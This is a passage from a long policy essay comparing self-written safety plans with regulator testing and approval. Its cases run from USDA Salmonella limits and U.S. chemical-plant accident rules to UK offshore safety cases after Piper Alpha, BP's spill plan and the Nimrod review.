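USDA kept testing after the ruling. It said that two failed series would immediately lead to an in-depth review of the plant's safety systems, according to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*. Before the ruling, a failed test had counted as proof that the plant's safety plan was inadequate.

The limits for poultry still work this way, as FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024) describes. Over a moving 52-week window, a plant may have up to 5 positive samples out of 51 for whole chickens, 8 out of 52 for chicken parts and 13 out of 52 for ground chicken. FSIS puts a plant in category 1 if its rate is no more than half the limit, category 2 if it is above half but within the limit, and category 3 if it exceeds the limit. The agency publishes each plant's category on its website.

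A plant that misses the limit gets more sampling and an evaluation of its safety systems. If the plant has not regained control or taken corrective action after 90 days, FSIS may suspend inspection, but it must find a problem with the plant's process or plan, not just a missed limit.

The effects of testing are easier to separate from those of planning under the later poultry limits than under the 1996 rule, which introduced plans and tests together. FSIS first set limits for chicken parts, and new ones for ground poultry, in 2016, when plants had been working under HACCP plans for well over a decade. FSIS credits the limits with reducing contamination and cites studies of chicken parts and ground poultry by Williams, Ebel and colleagues. The long-standing duty to plan is unlikely to explain this improvement, so much of it probably came from the testing, the publicity or the threat of closer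 inspection. This evidence is weaker than a comparison group would provide, because the limits reached nearly the whole industry at once and other pressures on plants may have grown at the same time.

Plants may also have improved by rewriting their plans. Managers learn from the test that something is wrong, and use the plan to work out which step to change. The 2016 limits therefore suggest that adding a test to a plan helps, but not that the test would work as well without a plan.

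Lower contamination has not brought a visible fall in illness. There were an estimated 17.1 *Salmonella* illnesses per 100,000 Americans in 2019, compared with 15.0 in 2006–2008. This is partly because poultry accounts for a small share of cases. FSIS attributes about 168,000 *Salmonella* illnesses a year to chicken and turkey, out of more than 1.3 million from all sources. If the limits had prevented a third of the poultry illnesses, the total would have fallen by only about 4%, which other changes could easily hide.

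Outbreak records are more specific but only slightly more encouraging. One study that FSIS cites found that the number of outbreaks linked to chicken stayed about the same from 1998 to 2017. Americans were eating 15% more chicken per person by 2017, so the risk per meal may have fallen a little.

The measure may be part of the problem. A sample counts as positive whether it contains a few bacteria or thousands, and whether the strain is mild or dangerous. A plant can therefore reduce its share of positive samples without removing the contamination most likely to make someone ill.

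### The 2024 proposal and its withdrawal

In August 2024 FSIS proposed a limit based on the amount and type of *Salmonella*. A plant could not have sold a batch of raw chicken or ground turkey if a sample contained at least 10 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per gram or per millilitre of rinse water and any detectable amount of one of the most dangerous strains for that product. The contamination itself would have made the meat legally adulterated, so FSIS would not have had to infer, as it did with Supreme Beef, that the plant was insanitary.

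FSIS also proposed to tighten the plants' own monitoring. Slaughter plants would have had to take samples early in the process and again after chilling, use statistics to detect when the process was going out of control, and send the results to the agency. FSIS would have phased out the old limits and their published categories in favour of the new limit. It had considered making plants test flocks on arrival, but dropped the idea because the research did not support a threshold and small producers said the burden would overwhelm them.

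FSIS expected modest gains. It estimated costs of $16.4 million a year, mostly for holding meat until test results came back, and benefits of $20.5 million. Only $4.4 million of the benefits came from preventing illnesses caused by chicken. FSIS also cites a separate estimate that *Salmonella* from chicken costs $2.8 billion a year. These last two figures come from different methods, but they suggest that FSIS expected its strictest limit yet to reduce that cost by well under 1%.

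FSIS withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025. It had received 7,089 comments, most of them from letter-writing campaigns and 1,415 of them unique (Federal Register, 2025). Commenters disputed the agency's legal authority, the choice of strains and levels, the science and the cost to small firms. FSIS said these issues needed more thought and that it still wanted to reduce illnesses. USDA also said the proposal would have imposed heavy burdens on businesses and consumers, according to IBTimes UK's *Nearly 19 Million Eggs Recalled Over Salmonella* (2026). The National Chicken Council praised the withdrawal, while Sandra Eskin, a former USDA official who had worked on the proposal, called it a mistake.

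A narrower limit has also stalled. In 2024 FSIS set a limit of one colony-forming unit of Salmonella per gram for breaded, stuffed raw chicken, which people often mistake for cooked. USDA has since delayed the rule, and Consumer Reports has urged it to reverse that decision. USDA now says the test it once accepted gives too many false positives at low levels, according to The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing* (2026).

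In June 2026 FSIS returned to the plants' own systems with a voluntary pilot. A poultry plant can join by measuring *Salmonella* at several points along its line, or by adding a critical control point to its HACCP plan with evidence that it works against *Salmonella*. Plants that measure along the line may ask to take fewer of the routine samples required before and after chilling, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026). FSIS also plans to try judging plants against its own limits over a window as short as 13 weeks, according to the NCC Washington Report's *FSIS launches Salmonella biomapping pilot for poultry processing establishments* (2026). A shorter window would show a recent failure sooner, but with fewer samples, chance would have more effect on which plants failed.

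### Plants with plans that still sold dangerous food

Supreme Beef had a HACCP plan when nearly half of its samples tested positive. Other evidence from the rule's early years also suggests that inspectors were not judging plans well. In August 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a report whose title called for better USDA oversight and enforcement of the safety rules. The following year the *New York Times* investigated what its headline called the risk of self-policing. *Rethinking Federal Food Safety*, a law review article, cites both in its account of the meat rule.

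In the deadliest recent case, *Listeria*, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator, spread from a Boar's Head deli meat plant in Virginia in 2024 and killed ten people. FSIS inspectors recorded 69 violations there in the year to early August 2024, including mould and dripping water, yet the plant kept running until the outbreak. The inspectors could have suspended inspection over insanitary conditions, a power that the Supreme Beef ruling had left in place. Cooking kills *Listeria*, so deli meat usually gets contaminated by surfaces it touches afterwards, which a plant's cooking records would not show.

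FSIS responded by expanding its own testing. Mondaq's *FSIS Announces Nationwide Expansion Of Listeria Environmental Sampling At Ready-to-Eat Establishments* describes a programme due to start in January 2027 and reach all nine FSIS districts by the end of March. When inspectors sample ready-to-eat products, they will also swab two surfaces that touch food and two that do not. Until now, specialist officers have taken most of these swabs, at irregular intervals. Beach (2026), in *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*, reports that USDA is also expanding tests at shop deli counters. Swabs can find bacteria in a drain or on a slicer before they reach the meat, even if the plant's plan does not mention that spot.

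## Chemical plants and refineries that write their own accident-prevention programmes

Inspectors have no quick test for how close a refinery is to an explosion, as they do for *Listeria* on a slicer. Two federal rules on dangerous chemicals therefore rely more on the plant's own planning than the meat rule does. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992 to protect workers. EPA followed in 1996 with the Risk Management Program, which aims to protect people and the environment outside the plant.

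### Two rules after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A release at the company's West Virginia plant soon afterwards raised fears of a similar disaster in the United States, and Congress responded in 1986 with the law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, severely injured about 100 and cost more than $1 billion. Congress then ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write accident-prevention rules, as Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) recount in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, a study of the first decade of accident reports under the EPA rule.

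The OSHA standard took effect on 26 May 1992 (OSHA, 1992). It covers processes that hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Among other duties, a plant must analyse its hazards, write operating procedures, train its workers, maintain critical equipment and investigate near misses (ISHN, *OSHA Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*). It also needs a written procedure for managing change, so an engineer who wants to run a reactor hotter must first work out the effect on safety.

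EPA's rule builds on OSHA's list by adding an estimate of how far the worst plausible release would spread, an emergency plan that the plant shares with the local fire service, and a five-year history of accidents. The plant sends EPA a summary at least every five years, and the first summaries were due in June 1999. The plant can operate without either agency accepting its plan, whereas in some countries a regulator must accept an offshore oil platform's plan before the platform can operate.

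### From finding a hazard to fixing it

The main planning step is the process hazard analysis, which the Teamsters union's guide *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* calls the key provision of the OSHA standard. OSHA requires the plant to first compile written information on its chemicals, technology and equipment. A team that knows both the engineering and the daily running of the process then examines what could go wrong at each point.

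At the factory with the toxic tank, the team might ask what happens if the cooling fails. The liquid warms, the pressure rises and the relief valve vents towards the town. The team notes what would stop this today, perhaps an alarm that an operator has to hear, and judges whether that is enough. If not, it recommends a better safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown. The plant must update the analysis at least every five years.

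The standard requires the employer to deal with the team's recommendations promptly, record how it resolved each one and set a schedule for the work. OSHA lets the employer reject a recommendation if it can show in writing that the recommendation rests on a factual error, is unnecessary for workers' safety or is infeasible, or that another measure would protect people well enough. The factory's managers could therefore turn down a second wall on the ground that a better alarm would be enough. An inspector would need to know a good deal about tanks to dispute this.

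This is still stricter than the Massachusetts law, under which a plant could ignore its plan without giving a reason. A written refusal stays on file and would make the factory look bad after a leak, and workers have a right to see the hazard analysis. But the duty applies only to what the team writes down, so the factory still has an incentive to leave out expensive measures.

The plant also audits itself at least once every three years. One person who knows the process can do the audit alone, according to EPA's *Program Level 2 and 3 compliance audits*. The plant must document its response to each finding and keep its two latest reports on site, but an audit alone does not require it to send EPA anything. Braithwaite's scheme would have required someone to tell the agency when management overrules the auditor, but neither federal rule does. The auditor may also be an employee whose managers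 decide what happens to the findings.

### Ten years of accident reports

OSHA's standard does not require plants to report accidents to the agency, so the accident histories they filed with EPA became the best national record. Kleindorfer's team, mainly from the University of Pennsylvania, had EPA's support and included two EPA engineers. They followed 10,446 plants that filed in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Each filing covered roughly the previous five years.

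| What the 10,446 plants reported | First filing | Second filing |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with reportable consequences | 1,139 | 894 |
| Accidents that injured employees or contractors | 761 | 540 |
| Accidents with consequences off site | 325 | 305 |
| Deaths on site | 32 | 47 |

Accidents with consequences fell by about 22%, a drop that chance is very unlikely to explain. Nearly all of the drop was in accidents that injured workers. Accidents that affected people or property off site, EPA's main concern, hardly changed.

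The team concluded that plants had probably changed what they chose to report, which would explain at least part of the fall. A manager has some discretion over whether a minor injury counts, but very little over whether the police evacuated a street. The team also cited research that attributed 83% of a national fall in recorded workplace injuries to new record-keeping rules. The property damage figures are evidence against a change in reporting, because managers had wide discretion over damage too, yet accidents with on-site damage fell only from 311 to 279.

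The figures could also understate the improvement. By the second filing, plants held larger stocks of dangerous chemicals and the industry was producing more, so a flat number of off-site accidents may mean a lower risk per ton. Some plants had opened partway through the first period, so they had fewer years in which to have an accident.

The larger difficulty is that the study lacks a good comparison. Bennear could compare states with and without planning laws, but every plant in this study was under the federal rule. The first filing is not a true baseline from before regulation either, because OSHA's standard had been in force for two years when the record began, and many plants must have been preparing for EPA's rule during the late 1990s. The study measures a trend under the two rules, and other causes could have produced it.

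On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed fifteen workers, which accounts for the whole increase in deaths from 32 to 47. It also accounts for 170 of the injuries in the second filing. The team valued the changes in deaths, injuries and on-site property damage, using the EPA's figure of $5.4 million per death in 1996 dollars, and found a loss of $2.7 million a year in 2007 dollars. Without the fifteen deaths, the result is a gain of about $19 million a year. The team warned against dropping such accidents as outliers, because preventing them is the purpose of the rule.

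A regulator might have to wait more than five years to learn from the number of disasters whether a rule works. Suppose 10,000 plants each have a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of a disaster on the scale of Texas City. Over five years, that makes five disasters on average, and a rule that halved the danger would reduce the average to two and a half. But even if the rule did nothing, there would be two or fewer disasters by chance in about one five-year period out of eight.

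OSHA had forecast that its standard would cut the risk by 80% within ten years. EPA lowered this estimate to 50% and expected its own rule to remove another 25% of the original risk. Nobody can check these forecasts properly without records from before 1992, but the later trend gives them little support, and EPA's subsequent strategic plan aimed for a cut of only 5% between 2003 and 2011. Europe had a similar law, the Seveso II Directive. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite a review of European records that found no significant fall in the rate of major accidents over ten to twenty years.

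Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest two explanations for these results. Either management systems matter less than experts believed, or many plants that had accidents did not have an effective system in operation, whatever their documents said. They prefer the second explanation, paper compliance, which is plausible but hard to test if the accident itself counts as evidence that the system was poor. A fair test would require rating the systems first and counting accidents afterwards.

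The rule probably also led some plants to reduce the danger from the chemicals they stored, a benefit that does not appear in the accident counts. The number of plants filing fell from 15,145 to 12,065, partly because plants cut their stocks below the threshold or changed materials. Some water works, for example, gave up chlorine gas to avoid the paperwork. Unlike some of the plants that drop out of the Toxics Release Inventory, a plant that stores less chlorine has less to release. However, some of the missing plants may have failed to file, and the team found that plants calculated their stocks in different ways.

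### The Richmond refinery fire

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and released hot gas oil that formed a cloud around 19 employees. The cloud caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 survived, one by walking through the flames in firefighting gear, and six people had minor injuries. In the following weeks about 15,000 local people sought treatment for problems such as chest pain and shortness of breath, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them. These figures come from *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone.

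Sulphur in crude oil gradually thins hot steel. Carbon steel with very little silicon can thin up to 16 times as fast as steel with more, and the specification for this pipe set no minimum silicon content. Sections welded end to end could therefore wear at very different rates. The refinery had mostly measured fittings that were high in silicon. The 52-inch section that burst contained almost none, and the refinery had no measuring point on it.

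A few Chevron employees understood the danger, and over the ten years before the fire they recommended several times that the refinery inspect every section of the pipe once or replace it with pipe made of a better steel. In September 2009, metallurgists in the company's technology division issued a formal report that called for section-by-section inspection of such pipes. The conditions in this pipe put it in the highest priority group.

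Work of this kind had to go through the planning of a "turnaround", a scheduled shutdown for maintenance, and meet criteria listed in a company document. The available measurements suggested that the pipe would last until 2016, so the planners refused to replace it in 2007 and again in 2011. They did not treat the metallurgists' report as a sufficient reason. The staff who had made the recommendation could have appealed to the unit's manager but never did, and no senior manager was responsible for making sure the refinery followed the report. Managers reviewed 26 safety indicators every week, but none tracked the metallurgists' advice.

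The refinery also relaxed one of its own limits. It required engineers to take a closer look when a pipe wall thinned to 0.14 inches, and the 2011 measurements indicated that this line would pass that point before the 2016 turnaround. An engineer had calculated that one small piece of the line could hold at 0.036 inches. The refinery applied that figure to the whole eight-inch line, lowered the alert level to 0.1 inches and left the pipe in service. The industry's default minimum for a pipe of that width was 0.11 inches, and that was for cooler pipes. Chevron did not require several people to review such a change. The fifth question for any planning law, whether the firm may weaken its own plan, covers changes like this one.

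The duty to resolve recommendations did not clearly cover the metallurgists' advice. It applies to recommendations from the hazard analysis team, accident investigators and auditors, and the metallurgists' advice came through maintenance planning. The Chemical Safety Board asked California to make refineries review, as part of each hazard analysis, how corrosion and other processes could damage their equipment. It also asked the state to make them use safer designs "to the greatest extent feasible", which the existing rules did not require.

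The existing rules require a plant to keep its equipment sound, and after the fire Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, proposed fines of nearly $1 million, in part because Chevron had not followed its own experts' advice. But no rule clearly required the company to inspect every section or replace the steel before the fire.

Richmond was not an isolated case. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), a set of slides for a public meeting, counts 125 significant refinery incidents in 2012. Later in 2014, the Board recommended that California require refineries to show they had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as reasonably practicable. It also urged the city and the county to pay enough to attract regulators who could judge such claims, because those claims would otherwise go largely unchallenged.

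### California's 2017 refinery rule

California's new rule for refineries took effect in October 2017. It keeps the hazard analysis and adds a damage mechanism review, in which a team works out how each process might corrode, crack or wear its equipment. At Richmond, such a team would have reviewed the sulphur problem, and the refinery would have had to respond to its recommendations.

The rule also requires a "hierarchy of hazard controls analysis", which ranks safety measures by how little they depend on people and machines working properly. Removing the hazard comes first, then reducing it, then physical barriers, automatic devices and, last, procedures such as inspection. For the Richmond pipe, steel with at least 9% chromium would have ranked far above measuring the pipe more often, because it does not thin at such unpredictable rates.

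The team must recommend the highest-ranking measures that are feasible. A refinery can reject a recommendation only if it shows in writing that the analysis contains a material factual error, that the recommendation has nothing to do with process safety, or that it is infeasible. Cost alone does not make a recommendation infeasible. The refinery may substitute another measure if it is at least as safe.

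Under OSHA's standard, the factory in the example could turn down the $3 million wall by arguing that the alarm gave enough protection. Under a rule like California's, it would have to build the wall or find something equally safe, even though the wall would lose it money. The state still does not have to know that such walls exist, as it would to write a prescriptive standard. But a refinery that cannot easily reject a recommendation has more reason to stop the team from making one. To guard against this, California gives operators, maintenance workers and their representatives a part in the analysis.

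Accident counts will take many years to show whether the rule works. Large fires have continued, including at Martinez in February 2025 and El Segundo that October. California had only about fifteen refineries when the rule began. If each had a 1% chance a year of a fire like Richmond's, a rule that halved the risk would prevent about one such fire every thirteen years. Refineries' written rejections of their teams' recommendations would be a quicker guide. If rejections are rare but the teams seldom recommend anything expensive, the teams are probably under pressure to leave expensive measures out.

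### The EPA's 2024 amendments

EPA has tried to add a milder version of the same idea to its national rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) required some plants to consider safer technology as part of their hazard analysis. The first Trump administration rescinded or modified much of that rule in 2019, before many of its provisions had taken effect, and the Biden administration restored and expanded many of those provisions in 2024. Each version brought lawsuits, most of which are still pending but dormant, according to the law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

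The 2024 amendments require third-party audits at some plants and require plants to document certain safety recommendations they decline. The documentation rule would have helped at Richmond, where the refusals stayed inside the company, but only if the metallurgists' advice had come out of the hazard analysis.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February 2026, would change both provisions and the safer-technology analysis. The proposal covers 14 areas and would rescind several of the most significant amendments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The comment period had closed by 7 August 2026, and Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. Sidley expects that rule to end up in court as well. Because the requirements may change, a plant manager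 deciding whether to pay for a safer-technology study has good reason to wait.

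## Offshore oil platforms whose safety plans a regulator must accept

An oil or gas platform in British waters cannot operate until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, has accepted its safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is safe enough to operate. Britain adopted the requirement after a platform fire killed 167 men in 1988. American refineries, by contrast, can run without any official having accepted their hazard analyses.

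### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's report

Occidental, an American company, ran the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 its night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform. Some of the men in the accommodation block might have lived if anyone had told them to escape any way they could.

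The energy secretary told Parliament in November 1990 that Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, had traced the disaster to communication failures and weak management (Hansard, 1990). The platform had a permit-to-work system, in which workers use paperwork to let other shifts know what they have taken apart. That system had already failed in an earlier accident, for which the courts fined Occidental.

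Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, only weeks before the fire. Cullen found their conclusions in striking contrast with what the inquiry heard, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). More such visits would probably not have helped, because the inspectors sampled equipment and paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Cullen proposed that each operator set out in writing how it controlled its major hazards and then audit itself, while the regulator checked those audits. This is meta-regulation with the added requirement that the regulator approve the plan. The government accepted his 106 recommendations and moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE.

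### What the operator has to show

The Safety Case Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993 and gave existing platforms until 30 November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. An operator works out how a major accident could happen on its platform and how likely each kind is, then describes its controls and its system for managing safety. Cullen also wanted each case to cover a refuge where workers could shelter from a fire and a way for them to leave, both of which had failed on Piper Alpha.

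The operator must also show that it has made the risk to workers from major accidents "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), holding that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Under this test, the factory with the toxic tank would have to build the second wall and switch to the safer liquid if the harm is to people the test protects, regardless of how much of that harm the factory itself would bear. It might even have to take a measure that cost $11 million and prevented $10 million of harm, because $11 million is not grossly more than $10 million.

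However, operators estimate the risks themselves. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) includes data on a steel platform from 1978 with 155 people on board. The platform's operator estimated each worker's chance of dying at about 1 in 260 a year before a programme of improvements and about 1 in 1,200 afterwards. HSE warned that such figures depend on the judgement of the operator's own staff and contractors. An operator that wants to avoid an expensive measure can assume that it would save few lives, and an assessor needs enough engineering knowledge to notice.

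After acceptance, the operator must follow the procedures in the case, and inspectors use it to decide what to check on board. The operator must review the whole case at least every five years. HSE must accept any material change before it is made, so the operator cannot quietly drop one of the main promises that got the case accepted. Smaller changes do not need acceptance, so a decision like Chevron's to lower the alert level for one pipe might have gone unnoticed offshore too.

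### How the power to refuse changes incentives

When a company only has to file or publish its plan, as under California's SB 53, it can carry on working whether or not officials have read it. Under the offshore rule, a platform cannot start operating until HSE accepts its safety case, so delay costs the operator money. Suppose a new platform will earn £1 million a day and HSE wants a £5 million improvement before it will accept the case. Two weeks of argument would cost the operator £14 million, so it would do better to agree. The operator has to show that the platform is safe enough, so HSE does not have to prove in court that it is dangerous.

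By the end of March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent 13 "Issue Notes" on faults that had to be fixed before acceptance and 575 on faults that might prevent it. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig, which had not shown that the risks to its workers were tolerable, withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. The changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

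Most objections had less effect. In a sample of cases HSE analysed, about 10% of the notes led to a tangible safety improvement. Operators clarified their arguments in response to another 45% and supplied more information in response to the rest. HSE argued that the larger benefit came earlier, because operators that expected close questioning did more thorough work before submitting anything. This is plausible, and one manager told researchers the rules "forced us to go back to first principles", but HSE acknowledged that the effect was hard to measure.

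Refusing a plan was awkward for HSE too, because it had to decide on every existing platform by the deadline and used the number of acceptances as a main measure of its progress. By March 1995 no operator had asked HSE's board to review a refusal. Operators may have fixed whatever the assessors objected to, or HSE may have been reluctant to stop a working platform over a borderline case.

### Releases and injuries since 1992

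The best long record of offshore danger is HSE's count of hydrocarbon releases, which are escapes of oil, gas or similar fuels. According to HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system*, the database came from one of Cullen's recommendations. Its data begin in October 1992, so there is no comparable count from before Piper Alpha and hardly any from before the safety case rules.

HSE grades each release as minor, significant or major, using definitions it agreed with the industry. The figures for the first two periods below come from WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2*, and those for 2012 and 2021 come from HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022). The 2025 figures come from HSE's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) and have not been validated.

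| Period | Major releases | Significant releases | Total of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997/98 | 13 | 139 | 152 |
| 2001/02 | 4 | 109 | 113 |
| 2012 | 8 | 39 | 47 |
| 2021 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

The fall is large but uneven. The total rose from 61 in 2008/09 to 85 the following year, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks*. Britain was also producing much less oil and gas by the end of the period. HSE's rate of releases of all grades, relative to production, was 67 in both 2012 and 2021. But serious releases fell by about two-thirds between those years, while production fell by only about 13% on the figures HSE used, so lower output explains little of that decline.

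Grading also involves some judgement. HSE reported that it had downgraded some significant gas releases in 2024 because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate (HSE, 2025).

The rate of reported injuries also fell, from 469 per 100,000 full-time workers in 2012 to 317 in 2021. Four workers died in those ten years, not counting deaths in helicopter crashes on the way to or from platforms. But most injuries are falls, cuts and crushed hands, so the injury rate is weak evidence about the chance of an explosion. Decades without another Piper Alpha are also weak evidence, as a clean record was for the toxic tank.

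HSE tried to measure the effect of the rules on risk more directly. It added up the expected deaths in thirteen safety cases that estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. The total fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. These were the operators' forecasts, though, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. Their owners were already modifying them, partly for commercial reasons.

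Other changes came at the same time. The government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989, and it made four sets of new offshore regulations between Cullen's report and March 1996 (Hansard, 1996). Companies also made their own repairs after the fire. In a survey of 21 companies for HSE, nine said that the safety case rules had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. The rules covered every platform in British waters, so there was no uncovered group for comparison like the one Bennear used to study toxic chemical plans.

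Acceptance also does not guarantee that an operator keeps its platform in good order. In 2018 HSE warned the industry about "stagnating safety performance", according to HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025). Moore (2025) reports in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* that inspectors rated 30% of the subjects they checked in 2024 as poor or worse and found 616 breaches on 102 installations, most often in maintenance. No workers died that year. HSE issued 23 formal notices and prosecuted nobody.

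### The walruses in BP's spill plan

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers, and BP's well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. American law had required BP to have an oil spill response plan, and the federal Minerals Management Service had approved it.

In June a House subcommittee compared the plans of BP and four other large oil companies and found them 90% identical, according to the record of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2010). BP's plan and three of the others discussed protecting walruses, which had not lived in the Gulf for three million years. The plans also listed telephone numbers for scientists who had died long before, according to *Markey Bill to Force Oil Companies to Relocate Walruses* (2010), from Ed Markey's office. Markey, who chaired the subcommittee, wanted to make companies update their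 plans.

The mention of walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, did no harm in itself, but it suggested that nobody had checked whether the plan suited the region. More seriously, the companies claimed they could handle spills much larger than the one BP was failing to stop. Mufson and Eilperin (2010) reported in *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place To Deal With a Spill* that each plan ran to more than 500 pages and that the agency approved every one. The companies had complied only on paper, and the agency's approval made this look respectable. Braithwaite had expected firms to copy one another's rules, but his scheme relied on an agency that would send weak ones back.

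These plans covered cleaning up a spill, whereas a safety case must argue that the operation is safe. The episode therefore shows that approval is worth little when nobody reads the plans critically, but it doesn't show how well safety cases work.

On 27 May 2010 the Interior Department sent the President a report on stronger drilling safety measures, its deputy secretary told the same subcommittee (Hayes 2010, *Gulf Coast Oil Spill*). That October the department tightened its fixed rules on well design and blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. It also required offshore operators to set up a Safety and Environmental Management System with hazard analysis, control of changes and regular audits, much like OSHA's standard for chemical plants. A 2013 amendment required accredited outside auditors.

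An operator does not need the department to accept this system before starting work. The presidential commission on the spill had recommended in January 2011 that the United States develop an approach similar to the North Sea safety case, with a risk assessment for each facility. The United States kept the management system rule instead.

### The Nimrod safety case

Britain's Ministry of Defence also used safety cases for its aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that the accident was avoidable and that the aircraft's safety case had been the best chance to prevent it.

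The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's Nimrod project team had drawn up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form-filling exercise.

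This is stronger evidence against safety cases than the walrus example, because here the safety case was supposed to identify the danger that destroyed the aircraft. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), Haddon-Cave also listed faults common in military safety cases, such as excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the equipment. He called the result "paper safety".

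Haddon-Cave, however, wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house and renamed "Risk Cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assuming the system was safe. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent airworthiness authority, according to a December 2009 statement (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

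Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod case failed because the ministry treated it as a purchase and had no strong independent regulator to reject it. That is a fair answer, and Haddon-Cave did not rely on hindsight alone, since he could point to errors that were in the documents before the fire. HSE gave a similar answer in 1995 to people in the oil industry who complained of a mountain of paperwork, saying that knowing the regulator would test the case had started useful arguments inside companies.

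But an independent regulator does not remove every cause of the Nimrod failure. Some offshore operators had also hired contractors to calculate their risks because they lacked the expertise or staff. Independent review was also not enough on its own to fix the problem of workers knowing little about the plan. In HSE's 1995 survey of 1,102 offshore workers, more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases.

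### What it costs to review the plans

A regulator needs enough staff to read the plans and enough expertise to dispute them. The opposition's energy spokesman told Parliament in 1990 that the Department of Energy had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of Piper Alpha, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. The energy secretary replied that there were now 60 inspectors, twice as many as in 1980, and more than 120 officials working on safety. They were probably counting different groups of staff.

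Assessing the first round of safety cases was a lot of work even for a larger organisation. HSE received 216 cases for existing installations by November 1993 and made assessing them the top priority of its offshore division. It had planned to complete 118 by the end of March 1995 but completed only 92. That left up to 124 to finish in eight months, more than it had completed in the previous 22 months.

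Reviewing every plan this way is practical only for an industry with few sites. At HSE's early pace of about 50 cases a year, the same staff would need about 240 years to review plans from the 12,065 chemical plants that filed with EPA in the mid-2000s.

HSE continues to assess safety cases after the first acceptance because operators revise them and new platforms need their own. It assessed 132 submissions and carried out 141 offshore inspections in 2017, compared with 57 submissions and 114 inspections in 2021. In 2024–25 it was regulating more than 340 offshore installations and onshore pipeline networks against their accepted safety cases, according to the *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025*.

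Companies paid far more than the regulator did. A survey of companies for HSE estimated that the safety case rules would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, or roughly £6 million per installation, including repairs. Before the rules came in, HSE's economists had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over fifteen years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents.

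A regulator may find expertise harder to obtain than money. Oil companies want to hire the same engineers who can judge a platform's safety case. The Department of Energy struggled to recruit them and had raised their pay by 23% by the time Cullen reported.

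## California's workplace injury plans and what inspections add

HSE oversees a few hundred offshore installations, while Cal/OSHA covers more than 700,000 workplaces in California. Cal/OSHA inspects 8,000 to 10,000 of them a year, an average of about one visit per workplace every 80 years. Even so, since July 1991 the state has required every employer, including those with one employee, to write and follow an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. Workplace injuries are common enough that researchers could measure how they changed after an inspector found that an employer had no programme, or had one and ignored it.

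### What the programme must contain

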